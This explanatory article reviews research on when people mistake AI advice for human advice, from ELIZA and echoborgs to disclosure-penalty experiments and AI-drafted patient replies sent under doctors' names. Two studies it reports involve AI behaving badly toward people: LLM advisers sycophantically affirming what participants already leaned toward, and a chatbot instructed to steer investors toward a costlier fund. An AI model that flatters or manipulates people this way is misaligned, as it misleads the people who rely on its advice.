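# When AI advice is taken for human advice, and human advice for AI

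## What a chain of advice is and how its source gets mistaken

A chain of advice is the sequence of people or systems that a recommendation passes through before someone acts on it. Suppose a patient asks her doctor through a clinic's website whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The clinic's AI system drafts a reply, as such systems now do in some hospitals, and advises against it. The doctor reads the draft, changes a word and sends it under his own name. The patient buys paracetamol instead.

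The AI system in this chain is the originator, meaning it produced the substance of the advice. The doctor is both the relayer, who passes the advice on, edited or not, and the signatory, the person or organisation in whose name it goes out. The patient is the recipient. A chain can have more than one relayer. If the patient tells her husband, who takes the same tablets, that "the doctor says no ibuprofen", she becomes a relayer too, and her husband has even less reason than she had to suspect that software was involved. The source label is whatever a sender tells the recipient about who produced the advice. It may name a human, an AI system or both. Here there is no label, so the patient infers the source from the doctor's name.

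The AI system in such a chain is usually a large language model (LLM), which writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text from everything written so far. It learned to do this from very large amounts of text and from further training on which replies people or automatic checks prefer, and it can write a wrong sentence as fluently as a right one.

### The four combinations of true and believed source

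The originator may be a human or an AI system, and the recipient may believe it is either, which gives four combinations. A man who asks his brother-in-law which boiler to buy gets human advice and knows it. If he asks a chatbot instead, he gets AI advice and knows that too. The patient asking about ibuprofen takes AI advice for human advice. The opposite error happens daily on the telephone, when a caller thinks the person answering is a machine.

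*Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* (Landymore) summarises Bloomberg's interviews with call-centre workers whom callers mistake for AI. Jessica Lindsey, who answers calls for American Express, coughs or giggles to show that she is human and offers to say anything the caller likes as proof. The caller often shouts and hangs up. One of her colleagues is asked about once a week whether he is AI, and one customer spent 20 minutes testing him. Many callers deal with a recorded or AI voice before they reach a person, who then sounds automated too because employers require staff to follow a script.

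A truthful label does not always prevent the mistake. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, others with another participant, and the researchers told everyone truthfully which it would be. Everyone who chatted with the LLM believed it was an LLM, but only 64% of those who chatted with a person believed it was a person. Of the human advisers, 60% thought they had advised a human. Anonymous strangers in a paid online study are easier to doubt than one's own doctor, so these figures probably do not apply to a clinic.

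Advice often comes from both a human and an AI, so neither label alone is accurate. A doctor might type three medical points and have an LLM turn them into a polite letter, or the LLM might supply the medical judgement and the doctor make the wording polite. The two letters could be identical word for word, and a label such as "written with AI" would fit both, even though the medical substance came from the doctor in one case and the LLM in the other. Some services combine human and AI contributions on purpose. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) recommends doing so when answering requests for personal advice, partly because readers may react badly if told that the advice came from an AI.

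Software that sorts texts by origin has the same difficulty. In *Prove You're Not a Robot* (2026), the columnist Rob Archer describes Pangram, a detector that estimates how much of a text is AI-written, AI-assisted or human. It has attributed to AI most of an article that he wrote entirely himself. The platform that offers him Pangram also concedes that it cannot detect whether a writer used AI for research, which may be the most important part of a piece of advice.

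### ELIZA and the echoborgs

People took programs for human correspondents long before LLMs existed. Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It scanned a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template and reassembled the parts into a reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could match "you" and "me", drop the opening words and return "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or returned to something said earlier.

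Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist may pretend to know almost nothing. When a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum argued that the speaker makes this assumption, and that it preserves the speaker's sense of being understood whether or not anyone understands. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes his report that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that the program was not human.

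*A Turing Test Passed*, a typescript in the Computer History Museum's archive, records a case of mistaken identity. One Saturday morning a vice-president of the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman found a computer terminal running a version of ELIZA and assumed that it connected him to the home of his colleague Daniel Bobrow. He typed that he needed the machine for a sales demonstration, and the program turned his remarks into questions, which made him angry. When he left out the full stop that the program required at the end of a line, it didn't reply, so he telephoned Bobrow, woke him and asked why he was being so "snotty". Bobrow needed a while to persuade him that he had been typing to a computer. The program's replies were poor, and the vice-president mistook them for Bobrow's mainly because he already believed that Bobrow was at the other end.

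A person who relays a message can have the same effect. In 2014 the social psychologists Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, of the London School of Economics, coined the word "echoborg" for a person who speaks words that a computer program supplies. *A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) reports three experiments with echoborgs. In one, the researchers told 41 people that they would talk with another participant for ten minutes. For 21 of them, a chatbot's replies appeared on a screen. The other 20 sat opposite a graduate student who received the chatbot's replies through a hidden earpiece and repeated them aloud. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who read the replies on a screen said that they had been talking to a machine, compared with 3 of the 20 who heard them from the student.

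The student seemed odd to them, however, and they looked for a human explanation. Fifteen of the 20 suspected that she was acting or giving scripted answers, and some thought that the study was about shyness or disability. The chatbots of the time quickly lost track of a conversation. LLMs seldom do, so a person relaying an LLM's words today would seem much less odd.

### What a recipient infers from the source

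A recipient can rarely check advice in full, which is usually why she asked for it. She judges the part she cannot check by what she knows about the source, so a wrong belief about the source misleads her about that part.

The patient also infers which errors to expect from whoever she thinks wrote the message. People know that a tired doctor may misread a dose or forget an allergy. An LLM can make less familiar errors. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025) compares a person who misperceives a shape in dim light with an LLM that invents a plausible citation. A patient who believes her doctor wrote the message is unlikely to check whether the leaflet it cites exists. People also assume that whoever can answer a hard question can answer an easy one. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) gives examples where that assumption fails, including an LLM that computed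 an economic quantity correctly and then missed a basic arithmetic question.

Those models were from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. The contrast with people is also only partial. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 LLMs on everyday questions that differed by a single word. Both groups did well on a question where the soup gets warmer, but badly on a near-identical one where the soup stands on a table and gets colder.

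An adviser's motives also affect how much weight the advice deserves. The brother-in-law may want to justify the boiler he bought himself. An LLM earns no commission, though the company that runs it may. LLMs also tend to agree with whoever is asking, which is called sycophancy. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, 87% of the LLM advisers affirmed what the participant was inclined to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. A reader who mistakes an LLM's agreement for a doctor's independent opinion gives it too much weight.

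A known human source can also answer questions. The patient can ring the doctor and ask why ibuprofen is a problem. The doctor can give medical reasons, but if he only skimmed the draft, he cannot explain how a particular sentence got there. When someone asks an LLM for confirmation, the request may go back to the system that made the claim. LLM answers also don't often give readers a way to check elsewhere. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined recorded conversations with several chatbots and found that 31.9% of the relevant answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% contained a web address.

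The signature also suggests who is liable. A doctor has a licence to lose and usually has insurance, and a patient who sees the doctor's name on a message assumes that both apply to it.

Finally, if she knows the source, she knows who has read what she confided. IEEE Spectrum recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA, insisted that he leave the room while she used it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students, one of whom used AI more than he or she thought wise because "I can check it privately without anyone judging me". If a hidden person is operating the supposed machine (a "Wizard of Oz" arrangement), a user who thinks the exchange is private has unknowingly confided in a stranger.

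Readers draw such conclusions from wording as well as from labels. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten dimensions, and they still ranked expert advice higher when the texts had no source label. The gap was mostly in perceived authority, safety and credibility. The AI advice did about as well at acknowledging risk. Style is a poor guide to the source when an LLM writes like a doctor or a call-centre worker reads from a script.

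### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

Researchers measure how a recipient responds to advice in three ways, which they do not always distinguish. Trust is how the recipient rates the advice or its source. Reliance is whether she follows it. Scrutiny is how much she checks it. The patient may trust the doctor's message and take the ibuprofen anyway, or doubt the message and follow it because that is easy. Either way, she may or may not read the leaflet in the packet to check it.

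Trust in an adviser can fall while reliance on it stays the same. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) assigned 2,610 people to an AI adviser with either no label or one of three warnings. A plain notice that the adviser was an AI had no measurable effect. Warnings that it tended to flatter lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. Because those falls in trust were small, a matching fall in reliance would have been hard to detect.

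The gap in trust was much larger in the donation experiment, where participants rated the LLM 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human adviser. But average donations were similar, at £25.80 after talking to the LLM, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences that chance could explain. These results don't prove that participants ignored the adviser they trusted more, because when the advisers suggested a sum, the averages were also similar, at £36.70 for the LLM and £35.90 for the humans.

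The two measures can even give opposite results. The eight students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed trusted teaching assistants more than AI but consulted AI more, because it was available at two in the morning and they did not fear embarrassing themselves, though eight interviews cannot show how common this is. In a larger fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between trust in an AI system and agreement with its advice, which means trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Sometimes both measures fall together. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants who knew that ChatGPT had written a piece of advice rated it lower, and recommended following it less, than participants who believed that another online worker had written the same text.

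Scrutiny is harder to observe because much of it leaves no record. Biswas and Lin counted a user's reply as scrutiny if it asked for support or disputed the answer, and found this in 28.7% of 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. Their records don't show whether users looked the matter up elsewhere. Agreement seems to discourage checking. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people who agreed with an AI system's conclusion looked less closely at its reasoning.

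Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people sometimes trust computer advice more than its record warrants and sometimes less. In the ibuprofen example, automation bias is a risk for the doctor, who knows that an LLM wrote the draft and may approve it because it reads well. The patient doesn't know that a machine was involved, so if she doesn't check the message, it is because she defers to the doctor. She assumes that he has checked the advice, so if he only skimmed it, it goes unchecked.

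## Experiments that hide or swap the source of advice

Most of what researchers know about people mistaking AI advice for human advice, or the reverse, comes from experiments that control the source label. Researchers give participants a piece of advice and name its true author, name a false one or name none. They assign the labels at random, so if one group trusts the same advice more than another does, the label is the likely reason.

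### What readers assume when nobody names the source

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column. They showed it one of Appiah's replies so that its style would be similar. The raters were 17 ethics academics and clergy, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online, none of whom knew who had written which answer. Some rated single answers for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Others saw both answers and chose GPT-4's as the more useful 57% of the time. The online participants chose it 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the students 51.3%, though chance could account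 for the experts' and students' preferences.

The raters in this experiment judged how useful the advice was, which is a measure of trust. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes it as a test of whether people could tell human advice from AI advice, but a reader can find two answers equally useful and still see which one a machine wrote. In earlier work that Meincke and colleagues cite, people rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of philosophy undergraduates and could also tell which was which.

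In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) gave each of 99 students at a Polish university one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health, all written by GPT-4. One was accurate, one contained mild pseudoscience, such as the claim that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one was largely invented, including the idea that electromagnetic fields from the muscles realign the nerves. When asked about the source, 61.6% of the students said the conversation involved an AI, 28.3% said it was between two people, and 10.1% could not decide.

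The students' answers about who wrote the dialogue had almost no connection with how credible they found it. On a seven-point scale, average credibility was 4.11 among those who said AI, 4.18 among those who said human and 4.10 among the undecided. Content mattered far more. The accurate dialogue scored 5.30, the mild pseudoscience 3.73 and the invented material 3.36. However, the students rated credibility before they were asked about authorship, so some may not have thought about the author until then. Also, only 28 said a human wrote the dialogue, too few to reveal a modest difference.

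Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested whether readers think about AI when nobody mentions it. They asked 647 Americans to imagine an email from someone called Alex, who was thanking a friend, applying to be a nanny, applying for an office job or giving a colleague feedback on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written every email. Some participants read only the email. The researchers told others one of three things: that Alex had written it word by word, that Alex had generated all of it with a chatbot and changed nothing, or that either might be true. The experiment measured trust in the sender by having everyone rate Alex on ten traits such as sincerity, skill and trustworthiness.

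The ratings below are in standard deviations from the overall average.

| What participants heard about the email | Average rating of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it | −0.94 |

People who were told nothing about the source rated Alex as highly as did people who were assured that Alex wrote every word. Zhu and Molnar conclude that readers assume a human author by default.

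The "either" answer also allows a rough calculation of how likely readers think AI authorship is. Suppose that a reader who is unsure forms a weighted average of the two impressions she would have if she knew. If *p* is the probability she gives to AI authorship, then

rating when unsure = *p* × (rating if AI) + (1 − *p*) × (rating if human).

With the figures in the table, *p* is 0.26 divided by 1.33, or about 19%. So even right after being reminded that chatbots can write emails, readers behaved as though only about one email in five came from a chatbot. Without the reminder, the same calculation gives roughly zero.

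Zhu and Molnar find this striking because 46% of the participants had themselves used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But someone who used a chatbot for one message in that time probably wrote dozens without it, so 19% may be a reasonable guess for any single email, though zero is too low.

A later version of the research added a second experiment, for a total of more than 1,300 participants. Molnar reports in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* that the result held, and that people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than people who never did. The frequent users differed only in judging Alex slightly less harshly once they knew AI had written the message.

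Readers do become suspicious in other settings, as many participants in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues did when they chatted with a human stranger. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon, where reviewers accuse unlabeled books of being AI-written. It cites earlier evidence that distrust grows where readers believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human material. Readers have a reason to wonder about an unknown author on a crowded website that they don't have with an email from a friend.

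### Separating the effect of the words from the effect of the label

If readers prefer a letter truthfully labelled "human" to one truthfully labelled "AI", they may like the human's wording better, or they may like the word "human". An experiment that uses only truthful labels cannot distinguish these explanations, because wording and label always change together. *Me vs. the machine?* avoided this problem by changing only the label on one ChatGPT text, but it did not test how readers would respond to a person's text.

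A crossed design solves both problems. The researchers take texts by people and texts by an LLM, and present each kind under each label, so that half of the labels are false. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did this with advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. They used 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4. In their first experiment, 641 participants each rated five texts, and one of the questions was whether they would be satisfied with the advice if they received it. These are the average answers on a five-point scale:

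| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 3.64 | 3.52 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

The difference between the rows shows the effect of the wording. GPT-4's advice scored 0.49 points higher than the human advice under the human label and 0.39 higher under the AI label, an average of 0.44. The difference between the columns shows the effect of the label. The AI label lowered the scores of the human texts by 0.12 points and those of the GPT-4 texts by 0.22, an average of 0.17. An experiment with truthful labels would have produced only the 3.64 and the 3.91. GPT-4 would have been ahead by 0.27 points, with no way to tell that this was a 0.44 advantage for the wording minus a 0.17 penalty for the label.

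In the table, the AI label lowered scores for GPT-4's texts by 0.10 points more than for the human texts. Statisticians call such a difference an interaction, and this one could easily be due to chance.

Chance might even explain the label's average effect in this experiment. If labels made no difference, a result this large would still occur about 4% of the time, and Festor and colleagues had set a limit of 1%. The effect was weak partly because many people had not taken in the label. Of the 931 who began, the researchers excluded 288 who could not say afterwards what the instructions had told them about authorship.

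A second experiment, with 500 people, repeated the label on every page beside a small picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label clearly lowered satisfaction, by 0.26 standard deviations, and the impression that the writer shared the friend's feelings, by 0.21. The wording still mattered more. GPT-4's advice scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than the human advice, so correctly labelled AI advice would still have scored higher than correctly labelled human advice. Both experiments measured only trust. They also used texts that earlier readers had picked as especially human-sounding, and GPT-4 had been instructed to sound human, so a more mechanical text might have scored lower.

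*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* varied the label and the writing style of the advice, rather than its true author. Each piece of advice had three versions with the same figures, reasoning and recommendation. One was written in the neutral, analytical tone of an AI assistant, one in the structured tone of a financial planner, and one in the chatty tone of an online forum. The 285 American participants saw correct labels, no labels or false labels. Compared with no labels, correct labels changed only one of the participants' ten ratings, the one for how well the advice fitted the person's situation.

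False labels had a larger effect. When the AI-style text carried a human label, its ratings for fit and overall quality each rose by 0.42 standard deviations compared with no label. When the label named a financial planner, the rise was 0.47. Relabelling the planner's text made comparatively little difference. The ratings of the AI-style text therefore rose the most under a false label, a situation roughly like an LLM's draft going out under a professional's signature. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* measured trust and the intention to rely on the advice, but participants did not have to make a financial decision.

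### The disclosure penalty

The disclosure penalty is the drop in a recipient's rating of a message or its sender when the recipient is told that AI wrote the message. Its size varies widely between studies. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, the gap between "Alex wrote it alone" and "a chatbot wrote all of it" was 1.69 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Festor and colleagues found a penalty of at most 0.26 standard deviations. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, 383 people who knew that AI had produced a text rated its trustworthiness 0.14 standard deviations lower than 391 people who saw no source. That difference could be due to chance, and the two groups hardly differed in their intention to act on the information or share it.

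The text's purpose probably explains much of the variation. Zhu and Molnar start from signalling theory, which holds that a message reveals more about its sender if it took more effort to produce. A thank-you letter is valuable partly because a friend took the time to write it. When participants learned that a chatbot had written the letter, one called the sender, Alex, "lazy and insincere", and another was hurt that Alex hadn't taken the time. Readers don't expect a factual text to show that its author cares. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, which reports research from 2023, found a similar split between author and content. Readers who knew that AI had written solutions to social and personal problems thought less of the author's competence but no less of the advice.

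The wording of the label matters too. Zhu and Molnar's participants heard that Alex had not altered a single word, which is the least flattering way to describe using a chatbot. In an experiment on apologies that they cite, the penalty shrank when the sender had used AI only to translate or to correct grammar. But partial use still carried a penalty in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, by Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins. They showed 547 people a work email or a social media post in favour of remote working, and said that its author, "JT", had written it alone, had used AI to refine it or had left it entirely to AI. Readers gave both kinds of AI involvement lower ratings for trustworthiness and authenticity, and said they were less willing to rely on the text, though the experiment did not measure whether they actually relied on it.

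The same participants thought it important that people disclose their use of AI. Sahebi and colleagues call this a disclosure paradox, because readers ask for honesty and then penalise it. Someone who doesn't disclose their use of AI benefits fully from the assumption that a human wrote the message. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosure lowered trust, whether or not the participants already suspected AI. (Researchers preregister an experiment by publishing their predictions and analysis plan in advance.)

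Several experiments found no penalty for AI, or a preference for it. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, one player received a message from another. Whether the sender disclosed AI help, disclosed writing alone or disclosed nothing made no detectable difference to trust, measured objectively or by self-report. *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* asked people to make judgements about matches at the 2024 Olympic Games. They were slightly more confident in their own answers after seeing information labelled as AI than as expert. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people considered advice more credible and more worth taking when it came from a licensed nurse, but whether it matched their expectations mattered more. A patient who expects to hear that ibuprofen is harmless may resist a correct warning from either a nurse or an AI.

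The Wharton researchers also tried to measure the penalty. They asked 642 people about the dilemmas from The Ethicist under three conditions. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% said they would rather get it from a human expert than from an AI. Among people who saw Appiah's answer and the AI's with truthful labels, 53.2% preferred Appiah's, compared with 46.3% of those who saw them without labels. This difference of about seven percentage points is a disclosure penalty. Meincke and colleagues interpret the larger fall from 72.6% as evidence that people overcome their aversion once they see good AI advice. But the question had also changed, from whom people would like to ask to which answer was more useful. Someone might well find an AI's answer better and still want to take her own dilemma to a person.

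### When people have to act on the advice

Apart from the message game and the Olympic judgements, everything so far concerns what people think of advice. A meta-analysis of many earlier experiments suggests that their preferences change when they must decide whether to follow it. According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people making that decision generally preferred human advice, while people who only evaluated the content showed no significant preference. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little to do with the person making it.

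The two groups of experiments may differ in more than whether people have to act. Bystanders examine the advice itself, whereas a person choosing between advisers may have only descriptions of them. In the Wharton experiment, people favoured humans most strongly before they had read anything, so some of the gap between deciders and bystanders may arise because some deciders choose before reading any advice.

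The clearest evidence on reliance outside the laboratory comes from *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with one of Germany's largest savings banks in the autumn of 2021. The AI, a neural network rather than an LLM, predicted whether a borrower would repay a personal loan and was right for 73% of the loans in a test set. Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers assessed loans, first alone and then with the network's risk rating. For each of ten loans, their most common final verdict became the joint advice of banker and AI.

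Customers visiting two branches then decided whether to invest €100 in each loan, received advice and decided again. A lottery picked some customers to receive the real outcome of one decision. Of the 130 people in the analysis, 45 received the network's own advice and knew it came from an AI. Another 42 received the joint advice and knew that a banker had worked with an AI. The remaining 43 also received the joint advice but were told only that it came from a banker.

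Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker had worked with the AI than when the AI had worked alone. The researchers adjusted for the fact that the joint advice sometimes differed from the AI's. On the four loans where the two were identical, customers followed the joint advice 79.2% of the time and the AI's 68.3%. Most of the effect came from risky loans. In an online repeat with 87 participants, everyone received the same recommendations and was told that the recommendations were right about 70% of the time. People again followed the joint advice more often, 71% of the time compared with 65% for the AI's. Yang and colleagues attribute this to emotional trust in the banker, since they found no sign that people thought the pair was more accurate.

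Hiding the AI made less difference than adding the banker. Customers who did not know about the AI followed the joint advice 5.4 percentage points more often than customers who did. This difference could be due to chance, but there were too few customers to estimate it precisely. The true effect of hiding the AI could plausibly be anywhere from an increase of about 13 points to a decrease of about 2, so telling customers about the AI could still make them substantially less likely to follow the advice.

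No customers received the joint advice under an AI label alone. The researchers considered this but thought it ethically risky to conceal that bankers had made the final decisions. The experiment therefore covers customers mistaking joint advice for purely human advice, but not for purely AI advice.

The extra reliance earned the customers money because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Yang and colleagues warn that customers would presumably follow a banker and an AI just as readily if the AI were bad.

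Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, also measured reliance, and found AI advisers more influential than human ones. Their participants chose between two providers of the same index fund. One provider's fees made it the worse choice however the market moved, but this was hard to see. Some participants could chat with an adviser built on GPT-5 mini and instructed to promote one provider. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better provider rose by 23.6 percentage points when the adviser promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when the adviser promoted the worse one.

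A chatbot presented as belonging to the participant's bank influenced choices more than human advisers who earned a commission for the same task. When promoting the better provider, the chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 9.9 points more than the humans did, and when promoting the worse one, it lowered that share by 13.6 points more. These humans were amateurs, but professional financial advisers narrowed the gap without closing it. Participants' knowledge that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no measurable difference.

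The two results are easier to reconcile given what each adviser could do. The bank's customers saw a recommendation and a risk rating but no argument, so they had little to judge except the source. The chatbot could argue with each investor, and it argued well. Because participants knew which kind of adviser they had, the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of what the adviser said. *Justification optional* is evidence against assuming that reasons always make advice more persuasive. In its experiment, 1,269 people facing moral dilemmas found advice no more acceptable with reasons than without them, whether the adviser was supposedly a chatbot or a human.

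*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* tested the effect of the label alone in a long argument. A chatbot debated people who believed conspiracy theories about health. The researchers told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a person, such as a journalist or a social worker in training, and kept its instructions the same. Participants' confidence in the theory fell 13.8 percentage points more than in a control group under the human label and about 7.9 points more under the AI label, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations between the labels. The analysis left out 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, so the larger figure applies to people who were deceived. A change of belief is closer to reliance than to trust, since the participants had accepted at least some of what they heard.

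In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 participants in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice.

### Whether an AI label makes readers more careful

Some researchers think an AI label makes readers more careful, while others suspect it only makes them like the advice less. If the label makes readers more careful, they should give lower ratings to bad advice but not to good advice, whereas readers who simply dislike AI should rate both lower.

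Few experiments can test this, because most ask readers only for their opinions and don't measure scrutiny, for example by counting the errors readers catch, the sources they open or the time they spend. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its 505 American participants rated the logical soundness of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should go on fearing snakes because they always have. A low score for one of these comments means the reader noticed something wrong. People had written all of the comments with AI assistance, but each participant saw one of four labels or none.

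| Label | Soundness score given to fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments scored about the same under every label, averaging 3.84. Readers who saw "AI" or no label therefore separated good reasoning from bad equally well, and much better than readers who saw "human". The human label made readers' judgement considerably worse, which explains the gap without assuming that the AI label made them more careful.

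The time participants took fits the same pattern. Those who saw "human" or "human with AI assistance" spent an average of 25 minutes and 5 seconds, while the others spent 28 minutes and 17 seconds. The difference is six seconds for each of the 32 comments. That might be enough time to reread a sentence, but participants who took longer did not necessarily read more carefully.

Nahar and colleagues' participants responded to unlabelled comments as if they had been labelled "AI". This seems to contradict Zhu and Molnar, whose participants treated an unlabelled email like a human one, but the tasks were very different. Nahar and colleagues introduced their participants to fallacies and asked them to judge strangers' reasoning, while Zhu and Molnar asked for a first impression of someone who had sent an email. Readers who are already looking for mistakes may not become more careful when told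 that AI wrote the text, but can still become less careful when told that a person did.

Participants took the label "human with AI assistance" to mean that AI had polished a person's ideas, and "AI with human assistance" to mean that a person had refined an AI's ideas. The first label was accurate for every comment, but it was also one of the two labels under which participants missed the most fallacies. Accurate disclosure of mixed authorship can therefore make people less critical of what they read.

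There is otherwise little evidence that an AI label makes people read more closely. In the financial-advice study, people noticed differences in style most when the advice was labelled as AI. Under that label, they rated the planner's version 0.49 standard deviations more readable than the AI-style version and 0.47 less misleading. The researchers suggest that the label may have prompted closer reading, but the comparison was exploratory. Festor and colleagues' figures show no such effect. If the AI label had made readers more discerning, the gap between the higher-rated and lower-rated advice should have been wider under that label, but it was 0.39 points, compared with 0.49 under the human label.

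An AI label did not protect readers from misleading material in other studies either. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, people read a misleading text about trickle-down economics, which influenced them regardless of whether the stated author was a human or an AI. Greubel and colleagues' investors knew they were talking to a chatbot, and many still chose the worse fund on its advice. For personal messages, dislike is the simpler explanation. Zhu and Molnar's email contained no error for a careful reader to find, but people still thought much less of Alex when they learned a chatbot had written it.

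Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments and labels to three LLMs from 2025, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels had no detectable effect on how well the models separated sound comments from fallacious ones. Gemini scored sound comments 1.24 points above fallacious ones, GPT-5.2 0.70 points and Claude 0.66. The gap was about 1.4 points for people who saw no label, larger than for any of the models, but only about 0.5 for people who saw the label "human". The models were more easily misled by appeals to nature and tradition, and people by hasty generalisations. An LLM might therefore be a useful second reader for someone who relies too much on who signed a message, at least when the fault is in the reasoning. Other work that Nahar and colleagues cite found that source labels do affect LLMs when they judge how trustworthy a text is.

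## AI-drafted replies sent under a doctor's name

Many American hospitals now answer real patients in the same way as the imaginary one who asked about ibuprofen. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes. The number of messages patients wrote rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to Olsen's (2026) *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds*.

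### From the patient's question to the doctor's signature

The patient types her question into a patient portal, the website or app where she also sees her test results. The message arrives in an inbox in the clinic's electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts. An LLM drafts a reply based on the message and, often, information from her chart. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the clinician then sees the message with the draft below it, and either works from the draft or writes a reply from scratch. Either way, the patient receives the reply as a message from her clinician.

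The patient sees the doctor's name on the message whether the advice came from the doctor or the LLM. It came from the LLM if the doctor sent the draft unchanged, and from the doctor if she ignored the draft. In one trial that Hu and colleagues review, physicians kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive edits, so some of the courteous wording came from the LLM and much of the medical content came from the physicians.

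She would also struggle to tell AI and human replies apart by their text. In a survey of 392 Americans, respondents correctly identified AI and human replies about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another hospital's tests, patient advisers could not tell who had written 76% of the messages. Both studies used LLMs that are now several years old.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

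Clinicians ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024, through the logs of its record software, and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, but nobody answered 80% of the messages. The 19.4% probably covers only answered messages, because if it covered all of them, nearly every reply would have begun as a draft.

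Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% after the health system improved the LLM's instructions. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, and support staff preferred more empathetic ones. The drafts cut the time to answer a message by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, but staff needed slightly more steps to handle each message.

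Other hospitals had similar results. Two of the projects that Hu and colleagues review reported use rates of 12% and 20%. At a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a later period, after nurses had joined the physicians. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 35 studies of AI drafts and found that clinicians in real hospitals seldom used them, nearly always had to edit them and did not consistently save time.

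More recent results are also mixed. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a study in which clinicians who adopted a drafting tool took longer to answer patients overall, but answered faster when they used a draft. Their after-hours work did not fall. Clinicians may be using drafts for the easy messages and losing time reading the drafts they reject. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues that measured the time spent on different kinds of edits. Edits about the meaning of clinical findings took longest per message, while edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were more frequent.

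### How close the drafts come to a doctor's own reply

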